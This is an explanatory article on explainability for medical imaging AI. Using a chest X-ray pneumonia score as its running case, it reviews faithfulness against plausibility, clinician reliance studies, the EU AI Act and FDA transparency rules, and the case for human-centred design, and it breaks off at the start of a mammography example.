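# Explainability requirements for medical imaging AI and the case for human-centred design

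## Medical imaging AI, explanations and trust

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs or tissue slides and gives clinicians a result such as a warning, a probability of disease or a draft report. Most recent systems are deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of example images. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorisations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology, the specialty that reads medical images. The yearly total rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The list covers what companies may sell in the United States, which can differ a good deal from what hospitals use. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and similar machines,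 whose AI typically improves the picture or automates the set-up rather than offering a diagnosis.

Networks that offer a diagnosis rarely come with a readable account of how they reached it, but the clinician still has to decide whether to act on it. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that accompany an AI output with information meant to show why the system produced it. People disagree about how much that information helps, and an invented case makes the disagreement easier to follow. A 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. She is too weak to stand, so a radiographer takes her chest X-ray in bed with a portable machine. A network gives the image a score of 0.90 for pneumonia.

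### From image to score

To a computer the X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. Software resizes the grid to the dimensions the network expects and standardises the values. The numbers then go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. In a convolutional network, long the standard type for images, the early layers slide small grids of weights across the whole picture and respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The last layer reduces everything to one number, z, and a fixed formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

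p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this X-ray z came out at about 2.2, which gives 0.90. A z of 0 would have given 0.50.

To train a network to detect pneumonia, developers feed it thousands of X-rays already labelled as showing pneumonia or not, and an optimisation procedure adjusts every weight a little at a time to reduce the error. The developers can then inspect each weight and repeat each multiplication, but the numbers do not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise. According to *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), researchers understand the general learning mechanism, but the specific associations that a network learns remain unexplained. This is why such networks are commonly called "black boxes".

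Rahman and colleagues set out three properties that would make a model transparent, and deep networks lack all of them. First, a person could work through the whole computation in a reasonable time, but a deep network may have millions of weights. Second, every input and weight would have an intelligible meaning, but the brightness of one pixel has none. Third, training on the same data would always lead to the same solution, but two training runs of a deep network can finish with different weights. By contrast, a doctor can use pen and paper to check a formula that adds up points for age, temperature and breathing rate.

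The score is also easy to misread. It means that nine in ten patients with this score have pneumonia only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that someone has compared them with the true diagnoses of similar patients and found that they match. In their review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) distinguish how strongly a model favours an answer from how reliable the answer is, and point out that a model can attach a high probability to a mistake. Uncertainty quantification tries to estimate the reliability directly. One way is to run several independently trained networks on the same image. The score looks steadier if they return 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 than if they return 0.35, 0.90 and 0.97, but this comparison does not explain why the networks gave those scores.

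The basis for a prediction matters because a network can be right for the wrong reasons. Durak and colleagues cite research in which models for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on signs that an X-ray came from a portable machine or a particular hospital, a problem called shortcut learning. Sicker patients get portable X-rays, so signs of the machine predict pneumonia fairly well in the training data but not at hospitals that use the machines differently. The woman in the emergency department had her X-ray taken in bed. Her 0.90 could come from a white patch in her right lung or from traces of the portable machine, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

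### Where the output reaches the clinician

Triage software moves urgent images up the queue. The woman's X-ray goes ahead of the routine ones, and a radiologist opens it sooner, perhaps without ever seeing the 0.90. The entry for triage software in FDA's *Product Classification* limits the information the device gives from the image analysis to the triage and the notification. Under that wording, an overlay showing the radiologist where to look would make it a different kind of product.

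The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers detection software, which directs clinicians' attention to parts of an image that may contain abnormalities. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent example that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. It uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks.

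Diagnostic software goes further and characterises what is there. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) defines disease classification as assembling a ranked list of possible diagnoses from the findings on the image. A score such as 0.90 for pneumonia would normally appear at this stage, perhaps above a lower score for fluid from heart failure. The US rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations) leaves the diagnosis to the clinical user and requires the manufacturer to show that the software improves readers' performance.

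Report drafting is the newest of these uses. A language model writes the description of the X-ray, and the radiologist corrects and signs it. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), a trade press article, reported in June that the FDA had given its breakthrough designation to a system that drafts text on more than 100 chest findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, announced the same status for another drafting product in November. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not permit the company to sell the device.

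### One score, several explanations

With the score alone, the radiologist can compare 0.90 with her own reading and do little else. Now suppose the software adds something.

- A heat map (or saliency map) is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most affected the model's output, according to some calculation. Here it glows red over the lower part of the right lung.
- A box is a rectangle around the suspicious area. It often comes from a detector that developers trained to draw boxes, in which case it is a second output and may have no connection with the computation behind the 0.90.
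- Similar past cases are earlier X-rays that the network represents in much the same way as this one, shown with their confirmed diagnoses. They help only if the earlier patients resemble this one.
- Named findings put the result into radiologists' own vocabulary: consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) present, fluid around the lung absent.
- A written rationale is a sentence or two from a language model, for instance that a dense area in the right lower lung fits with pneumonia. Durak and colleagues warn that such text may describe a believable line of reasoning which had no part in producing the answer.

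Each of these explanations concerns one image, so researchers call them local. A global explanation covers the patterns a model uses across a collection of images, so it could reveal that the network generally relies on signs that an image came from a portable machine. Rahman and colleagues regard global explanations as much harder to obtain, and local ones are more common in medical imaging.

Explanations also differ in how they are produced. Software computes a post-hoc explanation after the fact, for a model that was not built to be understood. The heat map is the standard example. A model that is interpretable by construction computes its output through steps a person can read. It might separately estimate how likely consolidation and fluid around the lung are, then add those estimates using known weights to arrive at 0.90. The radiologist who disagrees about the consolidation could lower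 that estimate and see the score fall. A post-hoc method can also produce a list of named findings, so the two kinds of explanation can look identical on screen, and she would need the documentation to know which one she has.

Developers train some networks to generate an explanation alongside the prediction. Rahman and colleagues insist that such a network is still a black box, not readable in the way a short formula is, and that someone still has to check its explanations. Many researchers loosely treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms.

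### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a heat map highlights the lower right lung and a radiologist sees a faint white patch in the same place, she will probably find the map convincing. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is accurate. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model used to reach its output. A radiologist can judge a map's plausibility by looking at it, but judging its faithfulness takes experiments on the model, such as altering the highlighted region and recording whether the model's score changes.

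A heat map can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. If the network responded to traces of the portable machine and the map highlights the edge of the film, the map is faithful but implausible. It is still very useful, because it exposes the shortcut. If the map highlights the lung instead, it is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this case more worrying. The map looks exactly like a good explanation, so it would make the radiologist more confident in a score that has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

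Clinicians' approval is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. A study that asks radiologists to rate heat maps measures how plausible the maps look to them. That may be worth knowing, but it does not show what the model did.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's stated or felt confidence in the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 study of radiologists, treats it as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. Reliance is what the clinician does with the AI's advice, and researchers measure it by whether the decision follows it. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a 2024 survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 25 respondents (53.2%) would trust AI assessments of screening images to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were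 uncertain and the remaining 8.5% would trust them little. These answers measure trust and do not show how many of the 25 would change a reading because the software disagreed.

Whether reliance is good depends on whether the AI is right. The woman may have pneumonia, or the white patch may instead be fluid from heart failure.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
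| **AI right** (she has pneumonia) | Appropriate reliance: she gets antibiotics | Under-reliance: the pneumonia goes untreated |
| **AI wrong** (she has heart failure) | Over-reliance: she gets antibiotics, and the heart failure goes untreated | Appropriate self-reliance: the doctor looks for another cause and finds it |

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, explains that radiologists may stop verifying an AI that is right most of the time. A good system's rare errors can therefore become dangerous. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, which wastes the software's accuracy.

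A doctor who agrees with an AI has not necessarily relied on it, because she may have already made the same diagnosis before seeing its advice. A well-designed reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret the same kind of cases under different conditions, therefore records an answer both before and after the advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, with AI advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the dermatologist kept it in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). Overall, the AI raised their accuracy by only about 1%. The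 dermatologists were classifying images on a website with no patient present, which may have made it easier to keep their first answer. Still, the result is evidence that doctors can rely on AI too little as well as too much.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, found that 10 of its 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. The review also found under-reliance. It adds that reliance can vary while stated confidence stays the same, so a questionnaire may miss a change in behaviour.

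A doctor does not know whether the AI's score is right, and explanations are meant to help her judge. A heat map over the edge of the film should make her doubt a score of 0.90, while one over a genuine consolidation should make her accept it. However, a persuasive display may make her accept the score whether or not it is right. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, notes that some types of explanation worsen the match between confidence and reliability by creating false confidence.

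### Four views and three questions of fact

One response is to require explanations. The argument is that clinicians are responsible for the diagnosis and cannot oversee a system if they cannot question the reasons for its output. An explanation also gives them their best chance of catching a shortcut before it harms a patient.

Human-centred design starts from users' needs and tests successive versions with them. Its advocates reply that an explainability requirement alone will produce displays that satisfy engineers but not clinicians. Durak and colleagues observe that current methods mostly aim at technical definitions of interpretability rather than at clinicians' questions. On this view, an explanation works only if its users have helped design it and it has been tested successfully with them.

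Others are more sceptical of explanations and would put the effort into testing. In their view, the woman in the emergency department is protected by evidence that the software performs well on patients like her, with portable machines like the one at her bedside, and an explanation may only distract from a lack of such evidence. Similarly, some of the Swedish radiologists would trust AI only if its validity was proven and it had been thoroughly tested with the mammography equipment at their own site.

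The remaining view is that developers should build models that are interpretable by construction, at least wherever these perform as well as black boxes. People could then follow the model's actual computation, instead of relying on a post-hoc explanation that approximates a computation nobody can read.

People can hold more than one of these views, and part of the disagreement is about values, such as what reasons a doctor owes a patient. Much of it depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether explanations describe what the model did. If post-hoc methods turn out to be faithful, the argument for replacing black boxes is much weaker, and if they are not, a legal duty to supply such explanations could do harm. The second is whether explanations change clinical decisions and help clinicians to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. If they don't, the case for putting testing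 first is stronger, even if the explanations are faithful. The third is whether design with clinicians leads to better-placed trust or only to explanations that clinicians like more.

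## The case for requiring explanations: what regulators and clinicians ask for

The radiologist who signs the report on the woman's chest X-ray is responsible for the diagnosis, whatever score the software gave. If the emergency team treats her for pneumonia and the white patch turns out to be fluid from heart failure, her family may ask why, and the software's score of 0.90 would be a poor answer. The argument for requiring explanations begins with that responsibility. A person who has to answer for a decision needs to be able to examine the reasons for it, and a score alone doesn't provide them.

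She also has to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose she reads the X-ray as heart failure while the network returns 0.90 for pneumonia. At least one of them is wrong, and the score doesn't help her work out which. A heat map might, for instance by highlighting a small consolidation she had overlooked. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe this as a plausibility check on the individual case. The clinician compares the model's reasoning with her own expertise, looks for errors or bias and decides when to overrule it.

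A pre-purchase trial on 10,000 X-rays might establish that the software is right 95% of the time, but a clinician could not use that result to determine whether it is right about a particular patient. An uncertainty estimate would help her judge how much to doubt the software's score, but it would not show her where to look on the X-ray.

Patients also have a claim to an explanation. In the pneumonia case, the doctor can usually give one from the X-ray and the examination, so the AI's reasons add little. Those reasons matter much more when software finds something that no human reader can see. Some systems, for example, estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that looks normal. If the software gives no reasons for a high estimate, a doctor who recommends extra scans because of it can't tell the patient why the estimate is high.

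The argument assumes that the explanation is faithful and that clinicians use it well. Haas and colleagues, who favour explanations, cite an experiment in which radiologists who were shown heat maps diagnosed more accurately but overruled the software's mistakes less often.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that reads medical images. It calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, here the hospital, the "deployer".

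*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and the known risks. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

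The same list requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A company whose chest X-ray software draws heat maps would have to document them. A company whose software shows only a score of 0.90 could argue that radiologists can interpret the number if the instructions state how often patients with that score turned out to have pneumonia. A patient's lawyer might reply that nobody can interpret the score without knowing what it is based on. The courts have not settled this, because the article does not yet apply.

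The provision on human oversight comes closer to the radiologist's situation. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
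- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it.

On interpretation, the article adds "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This wording allows for such tools but does not require anyone to build one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the statute. The duty on this bias is also modest. The provider only has to make awareness of it possible, which a paragraph in the training material might achieve. The article does not require anyone to measure whether radiologists follow wrong advice. A persuasive heat map could even help a company meet the duty on interpretation while making over-reliance worse.

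### Whether patients can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the Act generally does not give patients a right to an explanation from medical AI, though people often cite it as one. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" for people who consider that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive areas of use such as recruitment and education. Medical devices are classed as high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I instead, so the woman could not use Article 86 to question the software that scored her X-ray.

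Emergency triage may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as putting a triage tool that is also a medical device under both routes. The Act allows for this overlap by specifying which approval procedure applies to a system that falls under both annexes. On that reading, a patient whom software had wrongly placed at the back of an emergency queue could ask the hospital for an explanation. Software that moves the woman's X-ray up a radiologist's worklist is harder to classify, because it ranks images rather than patients. The draft guidelines are not binding, and their final wording could change the answer.

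Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital only has to explain the AI's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision. It could do that in a letter, without showing what the network responded to in the image.

The Article 86 right also does not apply where EU law already provides an equivalent right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, this mainly refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Articles 15 and 22 together support a right to an explanation. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not easily apply when a radiologist reads the image and signs the report.

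### Which devices, from when, and for how long

AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to approve the device. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer interviewed in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes in EU device law. His examples include software that analyses scans to flag or diagnose disease. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) also counts Classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk and leaves out the simplest Class I devices.

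The duties were due to apply in full by 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). As of December 2026, neither Article 13 nor Article 14 yet binds the maker of a chest X-ray system.

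Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before its start date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may matter for public hospitals.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the duties and systems affected, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. Companies could therefore learn a year before the deadline that some of the duties they were preparing for will not apply.

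A separate reform of the EU's device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could go further. According to Lölfing, it would make device law the main rulebook for medical AI and would probably move the AI-specific duties into rules made under it. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines, and the Commission must instead write the Act's requirements into the machinery rules. If medical devices are treated the same way, the Commission would decide the form in which the transparency and oversight duties reach hospitals.

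The revision might also change which software needs a notified body. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, notes that it relaxes the classification rules for certain devices, and Osborne Clarke says that changes for software could shift the boundary of the high-risk category. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Spanish news outlet Redacción Médica reports in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament will vote in December. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on a text.

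### The United States

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exemption has four conditions, the last of which resembles a requirement to explain. To qualify, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

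Suppose a radiologist records a 7 mm lung nodule in her report. A program that looks up the recommended follow-up for that size and cites the guideline could qualify. If the program instead found and measured the nodule on the scan, it would not qualify, however good its explanations were, because it would be analysing an image.

Image-reading AI is therefore excluded from the one provision of US device law that makes it a condition that users can review the basis for the software's output. The FDA instead reviews it through the ordinary device process, which relies mostly on evidence of performance. The rule on cancer-diagnosis software, for example, requires proof that the software improves image reading. The limits on what triage software may show even hinder explanation.

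The FDA gives more detail on this in non-binding guidance. Its guidance on clinical decision support, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. The revision allowed for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but kept the exclusion of image analysis. A separate draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the AI devices that the FDA does review. It recommends that manufacturers plan for transparency throughout a device's life and includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, how its developers tested it and its limitations.

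In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The regulators define transparency as how well a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They treat explainability, the degree to which a person can understand that logic, as one aspect of transparency.

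The principles present human-centred design as the way to achieve transparency. The regulators advise manufacturers to study users, their surroundings and their workflow, to involve users throughout development, and to consider when and where information should appear as well as what it contains. For example, a warning that the software performs poorly on portable X-rays is more useful on the screen beside such an image than in a manual. Researchers have made similar recommendations, notably in the INTRPRT guideline for medical imaging. The principles are only advice, so a company can bring a device to market without following them.

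### Does the law require explainable AI?

Articles about XAI often open by claiming that the law requires it. Whether that is true depends on which duty the writer means. One is a duty to tell users what a system is for, how accurate it is and when it fails. The other is a duty to show the reasoning behind a single output, such as the woman's 0.90.

| Rule | Information about the system | Reasons for one output | Position of image-reading AI |
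|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, limitations, risks | A description of any explanation features, where applicable | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limitations | Overseers must be able to interpret the output, by no set method | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for the patient | Generally outside, with emergency triage in doubt |
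| US decision-support exemption | Described in FDA guidance | The basis of each recommendation | Cannot use the exemption |
| 2024 transparency principles | Use, development, performance | Logic, when available | Covered, but not binding |

The rules in the table impose a fairly detailed duty to inform, but none clearly obliges the maker of image-reading AI to show why the software gave a particular patient a particular score. Article 14 comes closest, since it requires that the overseer can interpret the output, and courts or the writers of technical standards might eventually interpret that requirement strictly. The rules also set no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation. A company could add a heat map that has little to do with that computation, describe it accurately in the instructions as a visual aid, and look more compliant than a competitor without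 one.

Supporters of a duty to explain can fairly answer that the law is behind and should go further. They would need to specify what counts as an explanation, who checks it and which kinds of software need one. The people who would use the explanations are one obvious source for these details.

### What clinicians say they want

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees at one university's hospitals, asking 30 questions. The survey covered several types of scan and several tasks, whereas earlier surveys had mostly dealt with a single type or task. Of the 46 respondents, 42 said explainability was necessary for trusting AI.

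The same people were less insistent on explainability in their other answers. When asked about a specific model that consistently performed as well as radiologists but could not explain itself, most said it might still have a place in their work. They ranked performance first in judging a model's outputs, then its confidence in the result, and the quality of its explanations third. They also wanted validation, with 78% considering testing at outside sites crucial and 74% wanting prospective testing, which follows new patients as they come in.

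The researchers also asked what would make a model explainable. The trainees and the senior radiologists (those with more than ten years' experience) gave partly different answers.

| What makes a model explainable | Trainees | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| It bases its predictions on relevant features of the image | 70% | 86% |
| It shows heat maps | 65% | 79% |
| It uses standard scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images | 0% | 86% |

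Senior radiologists made up 30% of the sample, or about 14 people, so each accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's result. Even so, a gap between 0% and 86% is hard to attribute to chance. Radiologists already use the standard scores to communicate with one another, and it may take years of reporting to value them.

The most popular answer, that the model relies on relevant features, describes a good model rather than a kind of explanation, and a radiologist would need a faithful explanation to check whether a model met that description. Ketabi and colleagues recommend checking both whether an explanation agrees with radiologists' own markings and whether it reflects what drove the prediction. These checks conflict when a faithful map shows that the model used a shortcut, and a developer who adjusted the map until radiologists approved would hide the fault. The senior radiologists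 seem to have recognised this difficulty. Although 86% of them worried about bias in the training data, only half thought that an explainable model would be better at revealing it, and the rest were unsure.

If the AI contradicted their own diagnosis, most respondents said they would look for more information before deciding, and 26 of the 46 said they would study the model's explanation. Only three said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. This supports the argument from responsibility, since an explanation should be most useful when the clinician and the model disagree. However, respondents were predicting their own behaviour, without a patient waiting for a decision.

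In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) describe their 33 participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students and only 12% worked in radiology. Of the 33, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. Each participant then saw a chest X-ray diagnosis presented alone and explained in eight different ways, and rated each display on a scale from 1 to 5.

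| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report ranked first on every measure. The heat map scored lower than having no explanation on every measure except completeness. Ketabi and colleagues found that heat maps were popular, but they asked about the idea of heat maps, while Wagner and Schlippe's participants had to interpret real ones. The findings may also differ because few of Wagner and Schlippe's participants were radiologists.

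The favourite display looks like ordinary radiology, where somebody marks the abnormality and writes down what it is. That familiarity may explain much of its appeal. Wagner and Schlippe made at least some of the combined displays themselves by adding reports to X-rays from a public collection, so the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each method. Across all the methods, 50% trusted the incorrect ones. The heat map led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the box and report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The published results do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's wrong answer, so they cannot show that the explanations led to worse diagnoses. Still, participants could ask for explanations, be happy with the ones they got and accept wrong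 advice anyway. A regulator who simply required the most popular display would therefore have no assurance that it protected patients.

Clinicians' preferences also depend on what they can do with the information. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists about a system that predicts worsening heart failure from laboratory values. The specialists preferred a chart showing how much each value had contributed to the prediction. They also valued counterfactual explanations, which describe the changes that would have led to a different prediction, because these seemed to suggest what to do. Counterfactuals were the least popular option among the radiologists in Ketabi and colleagues' study, at 33%. A plausible reason is that a cardiologist can treat a high potassium level, whereas a radiologist can only interpret a patch of pixels.

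In a Dutch study, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts about decision-support systems in general, not only imaging. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on using the output and acting on it within their existing work. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting, which counts against prescribing one form of explanation for everyone. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they point to a need that the surveys, which listed types of explanation, could easily miss.

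Such guidance might tell the radiologist with the woman's X-ray whether the hospital has checked the software on portable images, what to do when she disagrees with the score, and whom to tell if the software keeps going wrong. The Dutch clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. The argument from responsibility is about a doctor who must judge a score alone and needs reasons for it, but these clinicians needed a hospital that would support them when they questioned the score.

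## The case for human-centred design

The rules don't specify what explanation a radiologist should see beside a model's score of 0.90, and clinicians' answers vary with their role and experience. In research projects, the developer usually decides. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* that explanations chosen this way may make no sense to the clinicians who receive them. The paper includes a systematic review of the field to support this argument and a guideline for developers. It uses "transparency" to cover both post-hoc explanations and models that are interpretable by construction.

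### Transparency as an affordance

Whether a patient gets the right treatment depends on what the radiologist decides after seeing the software's score. Developers should therefore care about how well the radiologist and the software perform together, and the software's accuracy is only part of that.

Chen and colleagues then borrow the term "affordance" from design research, where it means what an object lets a particular user do. A staircase lets most adults, but not wheelchair users, reach the next floor, and nobody could discover this by inspecting the staircase alone. Chen and colleagues argue that transparency is likewise a relationship between a model and a person, so a developer cannot simply build it into the model.

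A radiologist can look at the tissue under the heat map on the lower part of the woman's right lung and decide whether it shows a consolidation. An emergency doctor who reads few X-rays may learn only that the computer has found something on the right. The site matters as well as the reader's training. *It depends* (2024) tried three versions of a chest X-ray prototype in radiology settings in Kenya and Denmark, and found that what made the software useful differed between sites.

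Developers and clinicians also know different things. A developer knows that many heat-map methods produce a coarse grid that is stretched to the size of the X-ray, so the outline of a highlighted area means very little. A radiologist routinely interprets outlines and may mistake the edge of that area for the edge of the disease. She also knows that pneumonia and fluid from heart failure can look alike, and would want to know what counts against heart failure. The developer may never have considered that question, because the training labels were only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

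Chen and colleagues conclude that developers' intuition about what explains a result is unreliable and that they have to check it with users. They want developers to do this through formative user research, such as interviews, observation or trials, before anyone builds the system. Rough prototypes that imitate the finished software let a team compare several ideas quickly. A paper sketch may take an afternoon, whereas training a network that produces the wrong kind of explanation can take months.

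The affordance claim is persuasive about understanding, but people also want explanations to be faithful to the model. A heat map's faithfulness depends on the map and the model, not on who is looking at it. A team could consult radiologists at every stage and still produce an explanation that radiologists understand immediately but that misdescribes the model. Chen and colleagues allow for this by asking developers to check separately that the explanation is correct.

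They also think it is a mistake to choose between testing and explaining, because a validation study and an explanation both give the clinician extra information meant to justify the recommendation. On that view, someone also has to find out whether clinicians can use the results of a validation study.

### What the review found

Chen and colleagues searched three databases of medical and engineering research for work published between January 2012 and July 2021 and found 2,508 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 1,731 titles and abstracts, read 217 papers in full and kept the 68 that presented and evaluated a transparent model for medical images.

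| What the studies reported | Number out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Formative user research before building the model | 0 |
| A specific end user | 30 |
| A team of both clinicians and engineers | 33 |
| A design that drew on clinical knowledge or guidelines | 28 |
| A task that clinicians already perform | 60 |
| An evaluation with end users | 3 |

All 30 studies that specified a user named clinicians. Another 17 implied that clinicians were the users, and the other 21 did not indicate who would read the explanation. No study identified nurses, radiographers, hospital managers or patients as its intended users.

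Teams with clinicians drew on clinical knowledge no more often than teams without them (39% of cases versus 44%). A clinical co-author is only one user, and may have joined mainly to supply or label the images.

The studies were more thorough about accuracy. Of the 68 studies, 62 reported how well the model performed its main task, but 49 gave no other measurements and another 9 did not discuss the model's transparency at all. Most commonly, in 40 studies, researchers supported a claim of transparency by showing a few images with coloured overlays or a ranking of features and commenting on them.

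The three evaluations with users were small. In one, eight radiologists saw the AI's explanations, then predicted its diagnosis for an image and said whether they would certify it for similar images. They did this accurately, which suggests that the explanations helped them to trust the AI appropriately. In another, 14 pathologists rated a decision-support tool more favourably when it explained itself. Neither study measured how well the doctors diagnosed with the AI's help. The third involved a single dermatologist, whose corrections helped an algorithm to group skin images better than it did by itself.

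None of the 68 papers described formative user research, but engineers writing for a technical journal might not mention their conversations with radiologists. Chen and colleagues also praise several systems outside the 68 that developers designed with clinicians, including a tool for searching medical images and an assistant for pathologists. So some researchers in human-computer interaction were already doing such research, while the people who built explanations for medical images were not reporting any.

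### The INTRPRT guideline, applied to a mammography tool

The guideline has six parts and takes its name from the review's six themes: incorporation (of users), interpretability, target (the intended users), reporting, prior (existing knowledge about users) and task.

Suppose a company wants to build software that judges whether a mass on a mammogram is likely to be cancer and explains the result using BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Radiologists use BI-RADS to describe masses in standard terms. For example, a mass may have an oval or irregular shape, and its margin may be circumscribed (sharply defined) or spiculated (with fine lines radiating from it). Radiologists also assign a category for how suspicious the mass is.

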